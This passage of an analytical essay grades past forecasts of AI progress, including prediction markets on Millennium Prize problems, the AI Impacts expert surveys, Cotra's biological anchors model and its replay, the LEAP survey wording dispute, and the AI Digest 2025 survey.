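Two problems were settled within six months, so 13% was too low for the first event. But the 3% may prove very accurate. Daily Baltic reported on 3 December that the prizes were still unclaimed and that OpenAI would not seek one. Kalshi's rules also exclude counterexamples, and OpenAI had settled Navier–Stokes by finding a case where the equations fail. A forecaster who was completely wrong about AI could therefore still have made money by betting against an award.

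Other markets may be hard to resolve after the Riemann proof. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem* allows no human to supply any part of the solution, which would rule out a proof that Alpöge guided. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires publication in a prestigious journal. In February 2026 its few traders put the chance of no proof at 75%, of a joint proof by people and AI at 20%, and of a proof by AI alone at 3%. They correctly judged a joint proof to be the most likely kind, but thought a proof would probably take longer.

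Sometimes a trader's comment does reveal the model behind a bet. In Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*, one trader counted 500 years of work across all the problems and a single solution. That gives each problem a 1 in 500 chance per year, and for six problems over seven years

6 × 7 / 500 = 8.4%.

This model has the wrong structure, because it assumes that future mathematicians will work at the same rate as past ones and leaves out AI. Estimating the 500 figure more carefully would not have fixed that. Another trader in the same discussion did account for AI and expected a solution by 2030 with its help.

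### Riemann forecasts before and after the proof

Metaculus forecasters moved their dates for the Riemann hypothesis earlier, but far too slowly. In November 2025, a list beside the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave a date of December 2059, from a group question with 21 forecasters. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof in the 2040s as late as July 2026, and in about 2035 just before the proof was announced.

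Forecasters moved the date by more than twenty years within twelve months, so they must have raised their estimate of how fast AI was improving at mathematics, or of how much it could contribute to a proof. The repeated moves in one direction on a single question are weak evidence that they kept making the same mistake, because any forecast of an event that arrives early has to move earlier at some point. Mowshowitz also warns that many forecasters don't keep their entries up to date, so active forecasters probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

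The AI model Claude made an even more confident mistake. Asked for the chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Most 40-day windows do pass without such a proof. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest error was not treating the question itself as a clue, since people are more likely to ask about such a short period when something may already have happened. Leaving out a driver of AI progress wouldn't explain this error, and Claude could have avoided it by giving a less extreme number.

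The proof also changed forecasts about other problems. Within about a week, Kalshi's price for P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the Millennium problem of whether answers that are easy to check are also easy to find. Other mathematical results came out during that time, but traders had evidently decided that AI's success on one great problem made success on another much more likely. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low and the jump was an overreaction, while prices for several later deadlines were still too low to make sense. Traders with a consistent new model of AI progress would have raised those prices too.

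## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

The research group AI Impacts gave AI researchers a fixed set of questions, whereas traders can choose questions they know something about. It ran the survey in 2016 and repeated it almost word for word in 2022 and 2023. Some of the 2016 forecasts can now be checked, and comparing answers across the three surveys helps show whether researchers had a stable view of AI progress.

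### Who answered, and what AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading venues. The first two rounds covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 round added three conferences and a journal. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts found email addresses for about 20,000 authors in 2023, tried paying a pilot group, and then offered everyone $50. The dates below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Each is the date by which the combined forecast gave the event a 50% chance of happening.

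| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| AI better and cheaper than people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| AI better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025, she wrote in AI Impacts' FAQ on the survey's methods that the results were "coming soon". Sarma and colleagues were still citing the 2023 round in April 2026.

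AI Impacts also asked about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a simple program. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, even if no lab chose to. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance that a task was feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

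The 2016 list had 32 tasks, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that each researcher saw four, chosen at random. With 352 respondents, that makes at most about 44 answers per task, or 22 for each wording. A few unusual answers could move the median of such a small sample.

### How the 2016 forecasts had done by early 2023

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, graded the answers of those who had given years. He estimated that they had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within 5.5 years of the survey. He allowed labs one more year, until February 2023, to demonstrate the tasks, and judged that 10 were feasible. He thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15, because many of the tasks are hard to grade.

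Their Brier score was 0.21. Levermore then altered the forecasts to see whether different ones would have done better:

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.27 |
| Every date 1.2 times further away | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times closer | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

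He concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate about the overall pace and seemed to have some idea which areas would move fastest.

The second conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. Imagine a forecaster who expects 9 of the 32 tasks to be done but has no idea which, and so gives every task a 28% chance. With 10 successes and 22 failures, that forecaster scores

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 = 0.22,

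almost the same as the experts. Shuffled forecasts do worse than this because they are confident at random. Levermore also tried only one shuffle, and it was an unlucky one. His method rounds each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, and with those figures the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. The experts did beat that, so they knew a little about the order. But what they knew only just made up for the risk they took by giving some tasks much higher chances than others.

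His rounding may have worsened their score, but reading the probabilities off a straight line between the points they gave produces a score of 0.22, which is no better.

### Errors that cancelled out

Levermore noticed that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Grouping the tasks shows how much this mattered, though a few could have gone in a different group. The expected numbers below use the same straight-line reading of the forecasts.

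| | Tasks | Expected by early 2023 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and code | 11 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Games and robotics | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Images, sound, mathematics and other | 11 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Total | 32 | 9.2 | 10 |

The forecasts were nearly right for the total but not for any of the groups. Of the eight tasks that the experts had given at least an even chance, labs had managed four: winning at poker, sorting long lists, grouping unfamiliar images and answering factual questions. They had not managed StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, or folding laundry. Labs had also managed six tasks that the experts had given less than an even chance, including writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions.

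This is the conditional bias that made the invented forecaster Ben look merely overconfident. It also explains why applying the same multiplier to all the experts' forecasts didn't improve their score. Making every date earlier would have improved the language forecasts but worsened the games forecasts, so a multiplier of about one scored best even though it suited neither group.

The results for games call for some caution. If the ten outcomes in that group were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would see one success or none about 2% of the time. But the outcomes probably were not independent, and anyone who groups tasks after seeing the results can find a pattern. Also, AI Impacts asked what labs could do if they chose to, while Levermore could count only what somebody had publicly done. Labs may have lost interest in Angry Birds, in which case part of the shortfall in games comes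 from the grading and the experts were less wrong than they look. The grading can't explain the errors in language and code, where labs publicly beat the forecasts.

### The count after ten years

For 28 of the 32 tasks, the median forecast was ten years or less, which meant 2026 or earlier. For 15 of those, it was exactly ten. So many identical round answers suggest that respondents often used "ten years" to mean something like "not soon, but not very far off".

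How many tasks should have been feasible by 2026 depends on which half of the researchers one asks. Those who gave years put nine tasks at a 90% chance or better by then, another 19 at 50% or better, and three more at about 10%. That comes to

9 × 0.9 + 19 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 17.9

tasks at least. Those who gave probabilities for ten years ahead had medians that add up to only 12.9. If the true count turns out to be 13, the second group was right and the first was far too optimistic, although both came from the same random sample of the same profession.

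The documented count has risen since Levermore's. Asterisk adds high-school history essays, which makes 11, and two mathematics tasks now need a fresh look.

One task was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students. The researchers' median forecast was 35 years, or 2051, and they did not expect even a 10% chance until 2031. AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that autumn AI settled one Millennium Prize problem and helped prove another. Since the question is what a leading lab could do within a year, it would be unreasonable to deny that the Putnam is within reach. This brings the number of tasks within AI's reach to at least 12, not counting any others it may have mastered since early 2023.

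The other was proving theorems, with a median of 50 years, or 2066. Researchers who gave probabilities put this task at 5% within ten years. The forecast is harder to judge because the full wording requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top journals and also come up with the theorems. Navier–Stokes and Riemann are far beyond the required difficulty, but people had posed both problems long before, and a mathematician guided the work on Riemann. On a strict reading, neither result shows that AI can choose its own theorems and prove them routinely. The forecast was still badly off about when AI could prove theorems this difficult, which most people would have thought the hardest part.

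Respondents in the later rounds still got the order of milestones wrong. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. That gap was wrong, because AI solved such a problem in 2026 and had not written a bestseller by 2006.

### Did the researchers have a stable model?

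The groups that gave different totals for 2026 also disagreed about single tasks. Researchers who gave years put the chance of AI handling telephone banking within ten years at 90%, while those who gave probabilities put it at 40%. The figures were again 90% and 40% for learning half of all Atari games in 20 minutes, and 90% and 55% for folding laundry. These gaps are far larger than a small change in wording should produce, even allowing for small samples. But the direction of the gap varied by task. Levermore checked ten tasks and found that asking for a probability produced a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

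For AI that can do everything, the effect of asking for years or probabilities has been consistent. In 2023, researchers who gave years put a 50% chance of such AI 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. In 2016, researchers gave a median of 40 years for AI that beats humans at every task, 50 years for AI that can do an AI researcher's job, and 90 years for AI that can do every job. Since jobs consist of tasks, the forecast for every task should be at least as long as the other two.

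AI Impacts put the task and occupation questions to different people, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this gap. Grace and colleagues also mention two differences between the questions that might explain it. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about all occupations came after several about particular jobs, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles. But neither difference should change a researcher's answer by decades if they have a worked-out view of when AI will overtake people. Few had such a view, as only 7.6% said in 2023 that they had thought extensively about when AI might become smarter than people.

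Combined dates such as "2047" also depend partly on choices the analysts made after the researchers had answered. Each researcher gave three points, and the analysts had to fit a curve through them and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

AI Impacts kept every task on the list for its 2022 survey, including ones that AI had already done, and researchers predicted future dates for some of them. Their median forecast for AI playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027, although an AI had beaten top poker professionals in 2019. They gave 2025 for grouping unfamiliar images and for writing simple Python code, both of which AI had managed in 2021, according to Asterisk.

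Researchers may have assumed that no task on the list had been done yet, and so read the question as asking for something harder. That can't explain their forecasts for five other milestones, none of which had been met when they answered. They expected those five to take between four and ten years, but OpenAI released ChatGPT within four months of the survey's close, and Asterisk's judges ruled that it met all five.

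Asterisk also notes that nine milestones had been reached earlier than the 2022 medians and none later. That comparison is unfair because it was made about a year after the survey, when almost no task could yet have been late. A better test would compare the number of tasks achieved in that first year with the number the researchers expected. If they gave most of the 32 tasks less than a 10% chance, they expected about three at most, and ChatGPT alone achieved five. The forecasts did miss, but all five came from one product, so they are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones.

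Asterisk suggests that the 2022 forecasts were so poor because researchers may choose a number of years that sounds right for a task of a given difficulty, whatever the date. "About six years" would then mean 2022 to someone answering in 2016 and 2028 to someone answering in 2022. Between the two surveys, the median task's forecast date moved three years later, half the shift expected if researchers had always given the same number of years. Some of that shift was reasonable. Researchers in 2016 had expected AI to master Angry Birds by 2020, and when it had not, respondents in 2022 had to pick a later date, but this reasoning does not justify the poker forecast.

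But the researchers did learn some things. Between 2016 and 2022, they moved their forecast for the Putnam competition from 2051 to 2027, which was close to right, and their forecast for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037.

AI researchers also had sensible ideas about the causes of progress. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some of them how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade under various conditions. The median answer was 50% less if hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, and the same if algorithms had progressed half as much. Halving either funding or the effort put into training data would have reduced progress by 40%, and halving researchers' effort would have reduced it by 30%. These answers rank computation and algorithms highest, as the simple model of AI progress does, but they don't link those drivers to particular tasks. A researcher could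 know that cheaper computation would speed up AI and still have no way to tell whether AI would learn to write Python or fold laundry first.

### The thirteen-year shift

The forecast for AI that beats people at every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Such a large jump could mean that researchers had been guessing all along. Neither a change in who answered nor the wording of the question explains it. The 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as everyone else. Researchers who gave probabilities tended to forecast later dates, but even their answers implied a wait of 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022.

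The forecast dates for individual tasks came forward by only one year on average, but the expected wait for them shrank by about the same proportion as the wait for AI that can do everything. The average wait for a task in 2022 was about six years, going by the medians that Asterisk lists. Over the next 14 months, the passage of time and the earlier dates together shortened that wait by about 2.2 years, or slightly more than a third. The wait for AI that can do everything fell from 37 years to 24, which is also slightly more than a third.

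The shift is roughly what would happen if researchers had seen ChatGPT and decided that everything would come a little over 1.5 times as fast. The match is rough because it mixes two ways of summarising the answers, and because 11 of the 32 tasks moved later, which a general speed-up would not produce. Still, the shift looks more like a change of mind about pace than random guessing. But differences in question wording produced a 17-year gap in the same survey, which is larger than the whole shift, so the direction of the change deserves more trust than any particular date.

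### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

Wording has caused problems in newer surveys too. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 to the experts on its LEAP panel. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

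The institute had not asked for that chance. It had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert thinks 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% will choose it anyway. The average share to expect is then

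0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The institute planned to score answers by squared error, which makes 36% the best answer for someone who believes 23%. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. Hardly any respondents probably worked this out during the survey, especially as the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. At least one, a superforecaster, later admitted answering the simpler question by mistake.

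The institute asked the question this way because people in 2030 may well disagree about how fast AI has progressed, and a vote by the panel gives a result that can be scored. Ezra Karger of the institute replied that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, as it was one question out of 18. The institute has corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

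A commenter also objected that even the slow scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by 2030, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Someone who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the closest match, but calling this much progress slow may have raised everyone's expectations.

Correcting the report can't fix the data, because nobody knows how many experts answered the question as written. If the result in 2030 is far from 23%, it will be unclear whether the experts misjudged AI, misjudged their colleagues or misread the question.

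### Verdict on the surveys

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on the number of tasks AI would master, but this is poor evidence that they understood what drives progress. A forecaster with no idea which tasks would come first would have predicted the total as well. The researchers' main error was structural, because they knew the general drivers of progress but had no reliable way to predict particular abilities from them. As a result, they expected too much progress in games and too little in language and, above all, mathematics.

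Overconfidence explains less here than it did in the MATH contest. The 2016 ranges were wide, and by 2023 Angry Birds was the only task AI had failed to master by the date researchers were 90% sure it would. The clearest exception is the Putnam, which came within reach before the date by which researchers gave AI even a 10% chance of success. The 2022 ranges were less accurate, mostly because the medians were years too late for what language models could already do or were about to do.

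Elicitation faults matter more in these surveys than in any of the earlier cases. One wording implies 18 tasks by 2026 and another 13, and one puts human-level AI 17 years away and another 34, so much of the apparent forecast comes from how the question was worded. Whether a forecast is later graded a hit or a miss may therefore depend as much on which wording the grader picked as on the researchers' views.

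## The biological anchors forecast of 2020

Few of the researchers in those surveys had thought much about when AI would overtake people, and they gave dates without showing how they reached them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built the biological anchors model to estimate when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, meaning one whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She wrote down her steps in detail, so critics can point to the number or assumption they think is wrong.

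### How much computation a transformative model would need

The model treats computation as the main limit on AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the model, gives some of the reasons. Many successful methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computation, and performance seemed to improve predictably as they used more. Cotra measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

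Nobody knew how many FLOP a transformative model would need, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. It shows that general intelligence is possible, and one can estimate how much computation went into producing it. The estimate depends on what one counts, and she worked out six versions, assuming the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
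| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network as powerful as a brain, with quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
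| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Guessing the next word gives feedback almost at once, but running a company may give none for years. Cotra's short horizons go up to about 17 minutes, medium ones to about 12 days, and long ones to about 32 years. Longer horizons require more training data and therefore more computation. Cotra said the horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. She gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six anchors were much too low.

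### When a developer could afford it

Cotra then projected three trends. Hadshar (2023) collects the numbers in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the required computation every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

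For each year, the model calculates the probability that a developer could afford the required computation. This probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and the 80% interval ran from 2031 to after 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she recalls that these figures were close to her overall view at the time, so grading them as her forecast is fair.

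### Effective compute and Davidson's model

Effective compute combines the three trends into one number. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy writes it, for the largest training run, as

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent,

where "software" is the gain from better algorithms since a base year. Since the three quantities multiply, so do their yearly growth factors.

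Davidson built a successor to Cotra's model. He kept her estimates of how much computation a transformative model needs but replaced her fixed trends with an economic model in which research spending produces better chips and algorithms. As AI improves, it takes over some of that research and speeds it up. He also allowed for more spending on the largest training run. His median date was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's model.

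### The replay with measured inputs

In 2025 John Crox put measured trends from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI systems, into Davidson's model. Its date for AI that could do all the work in the economy moved from about 2040 to about 2030. Most of the same corrections apply to Cotra's inputs. The first two columns below convert her forecasts into yearly growth factors:

| | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
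|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.2 | 1.41 | 2.6 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.8 | 2.4 | 10.5 |

The figure of 2.2 comes from Cotra's expectations that a training run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and that one would cost $1 billion about five years later. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was the main error. Correcting it alone raises her growth factor up to 2025 from 3.8 to 8.7, while correcting the other two inputs together raises it only to 4.6.

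Published accounts of the replay give different totals for yearly growth in effective compute. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares an expected 3.6 with a measured 10.7, while Crox compares about 2.5 with about 12. The measured totals differ because Alexander uses a growth rate of 3.6 times a year for physical computation and Crox uses at least 4, before both multiply by 3 for algorithms. The expected totals probably describe different periods, since 3.6 is close to Cotra's rate up to 2025 and 2.5 is close to her rate afterwards. But Alexander gives 3.6 both as the growth Cotra and Davidson expected in effective compute and as the measured growth in physical computation, so one of the two may be a mistake.

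The difference matters over long periods. From GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35, near the middle of Cotra's anchors, is a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing the gap takes

12 / log10(g) years.

Counting from 2020, that takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year, which gives 2042, and 12 years at 10.7 times a year, which gives 2032. At 2.4 times a year it takes 32 years, which gives 2052, the same as Cotra's median. The exact match is partly luck, but 2.4 evidently describes her long-run forecast better than 3.6 does.

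Cotra's forecasts for spending and chips look more accurate than those of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who answered two years later. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. Developers had already passed $35 million by 2023. Hadshar put the superforecasters' forecasts into Cotra's model and got a median of about 2090. The superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, though their question covered only image classification.

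### Why the figure for algorithms was so low

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much training computation each one needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

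Cotra then assumed slower progress than this, for two reasons. Researchers could not yet measure progress towards a transformative model or work on it directly, as they can with a well-defined task such as classifying images. Such a model might also need advances in several areas at once. These reasons were sensible, but they moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and Alexander explains that later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

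Her adjustment was only part of the problem. Even a halving every 16 months is growth of about 1.7 times a year, well below 3.

### Was one number to blame?

Alexander concludes that the forecast's structure was sound and that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". He has a good case, because AI did improve mainly through larger training runs, companies did build the data centres, and progress was smooth enough for effective compute to be a useful measure.

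But the replay supports a weaker conclusion, because only the first of Crox's two changes to Davidson's model replaced forecasts with measurements. The measured growth was faster, which moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The second change reduced the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Crox made it because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work in AI research, though he thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. About half of the shift therefore rests on a judgement about the computation required, which is hard to check. His figure of 2030 is an average of this central scenario with a faster and a slower one.

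Cotra's model also limits how far algorithmic progress can reduce the compute requirement. For the medium-horizon anchor, which had the most weight, the limit was a factor of about 1,000. Halving the requirement every two years would reach that limit in 20 years, while cutting it to a third every year would reach it in just over six. Because both rates reach the limit by the 2040s, a faster rate hardly changes a forecast date in the mid-2040s if the limit is strict and everything else stays the same. Getting a much earlier date from the model also requires a higher limit or faster growth in spending. These are still errors in the parameters rather than the structure, but more than one parameter is wrong.

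A reader replying to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that she would have adjusted her inputs to keep it. The reader noted that her 2022 update shortened her forecast through about five changes, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The model therefore had plenty of room for adjustment. Alexander replied that she had only one usable study of algorithmic progress and little freedom to choose another number, and that her other inputs were roughly right. His reply makes deliberate tuning less likely, but it can't show what she would have done if the model had given 2030.

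### The charge of overconfidence

Marius Hobbhahn's objection that the model used single values instead of ranges can be tested against what Cotra knew. Besides the image-recognition study, she had a colleague's reading of an older paper on six areas of computing, which suggested that computing requirements halved every 13 to 36 months, equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 a year. If she had used this whole range with her own figures for spending and chips up to 2025, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude would have closed in about 21 years at 1.3 and 16 years at 1.9. At the measured rate of 3, it closes in 13 years.

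A range based on the published studies would therefore have covered a little over half of the error. It would have made the 2030s look considerably more likely, but it would not have included the measured value. Cotra had written that there was "massive room for judgment" in the figure, and someone who believes that should use a wider range than the studies alone suggest. Hobbhahn is right that the model was overconfident about this input, but Cotra's overall range was very wide because the anchors differ so much.

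The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that a model that looks complicated may depend on only one or two inputs. He thought the crucial one was Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. He mentioned in passing that the figure for algorithms came from one paper on image classifiers. He picked the wrong input, but his general point was right. At a growth factor of 3.8 a year, a tenfold error in the computation required shifts the forecast date by less than two years, while raising the algorithmic growth factor from 1.3 to 3 shifts it by about eight. If Cotra had run a formal sensitivity analysis, varying each input in turn, she would probably have seen that algorithms deserved more of her time.

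### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he argues that the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation a mind needs at that level of knowledge. Only the first can be plotted on a graph. He also argues that estimates of the computation needed are more likely to be too high than too low when they are based on today's methods, because researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation and rarely forget the ones they have.

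Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms halve the computation required every two or three years, which Yudkowsky thought greatly understated their progress. He pointed out that, at that rate, someone using only methods from before 2017 should be able to match GPT-2, from 2019, with about twice the computation. Later experiments support him. In a comparison described in an Epoch AI newsletter, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Both runs are tiny by the standards of real language models. Some of the Transformer's advantage comes from improvements made after GPT-2, but a factor of two still looks far too small.

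Yudkowsky was less clearly right about the method. He expected that if human-level AI came around 2040, developers would reach it by a method nobody yet knew. Alexander replies that no such break with existing methods had occurred by early 2026. The largest change was that systems learned to reason at length before answering. Cotra's model left this out, but Alexander thinks its effect was too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky had allowed for this outcome, since he said the date would come early either because current methods worked sooner than expected or because somebody found better ones. He was right about the direction, but that argument doesn't include a date that anyone could score.

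Yudkowsky also invoked "Platt's law", which says that forecasters always put powerful AI thirty years away, as Cotra did in 2020. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the comparison did little to undermine the report, which he saw as one tool for thinking about dates. Karnofsky has a point, because a suspiciously familiar answer does not show which step of the forecast was wrong. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky still calls Open Philanthropy's beliefs about timelines bad and "invalidly arrived-at".

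### How well anyone can measure algorithmic progress

The measured rate of 3 times a year is much less certain than it looks in the table. Epoch AI now gives that estimate a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. The newsletter's author puts the current rate at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and admits that this estimate might change from day to day.

One common method is to choose a level of ability, find the AI systems that reached it, and measure how quickly the required computation fell. Few systems have published figures, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the computation. At that rate, the required computation would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

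It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from algorithms. Companies spend billions of dollars on better training data, and Epoch AI's author suspects that data accounts for most of the gain. This matters little for grading Cotra's total, because her model used only the overall saving in computation, not its source.

A more serious doubt is whether computation and algorithms are separate drivers. In the experiments above, the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay of February 2026, explains how this can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and change nothing else until 2025, but their larger training runs make its advantage over the old design ten times greater. The usual method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody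 had improved them. The essay estimates that core algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself and its proper tuning, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, which is the rate Cotra used.

The essay doesn't vindicate her forecast. Its 30% figure leaves out better data and the growing advantage of the Transformer, both of which reduced the computation needed for a given ability. Its author also says they are not an expert in the subject. But if the essay is right, part of the error was structural as this report defines it, because the model multiplies two drivers as if they were independent when one depends on the other.

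That would matter most if spending slowed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computation also produces better algorithms. As a simple illustration, suppose physical computation grows by 1.9 times a year instead of 3.6, which halves its growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute grows by 5.7 times a year and the twelve-order gap takes 16 years to close. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, effective compute grows by only 3.3 times a year and the gap takes 23 years. Both versions fit the same past data, so a replay of the years up to 2025 can't distinguish them.

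### An event that has not happened

The climate replays could compare each projection with the temperatures that followed, but no such comparison is possible here because transformative AI has not arrived. The replay can check Cotra's growth rates but not her estimate of how much computation transformative AI requires. The replay's date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but these forecasts are not independent. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out that both Davidson's model and a later one from Epoch AI took the required computation from Cotra's method.

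If transformative AI arrives in 2031, it will fall at about the 10th percentile of Cotra's forecast, a z-score of about −1.3. That would be an ordinary miss for a single question, despite the large error in one of the forecast's inputs. If it arrives in the 2050s, her date will have been right even though effective compute grew much faster than she expected. That would mean she also greatly underestimated the computation required, and the two errors cancelled, as they did in some early climate models.

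## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

It may be years before anyone can grade Cotra's date for transformative AI, but she and 420 other people also made forecasts for the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. The AI Futures Project, whose staff later wrote AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, helped run the survey. The respondents' benchmark forecasts were mostly close, and their ranges were about as wide as they should have been. Neither Hypermind's crowd nor the crowd in the Metaculus AI tournament had achieved both.

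### The respondents and their benchmark forecasts

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers promoted it on Twitter, by newsletter and among people they knew, so the respondents were self-selected. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, found that 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected AI to beat people at every cognitive task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

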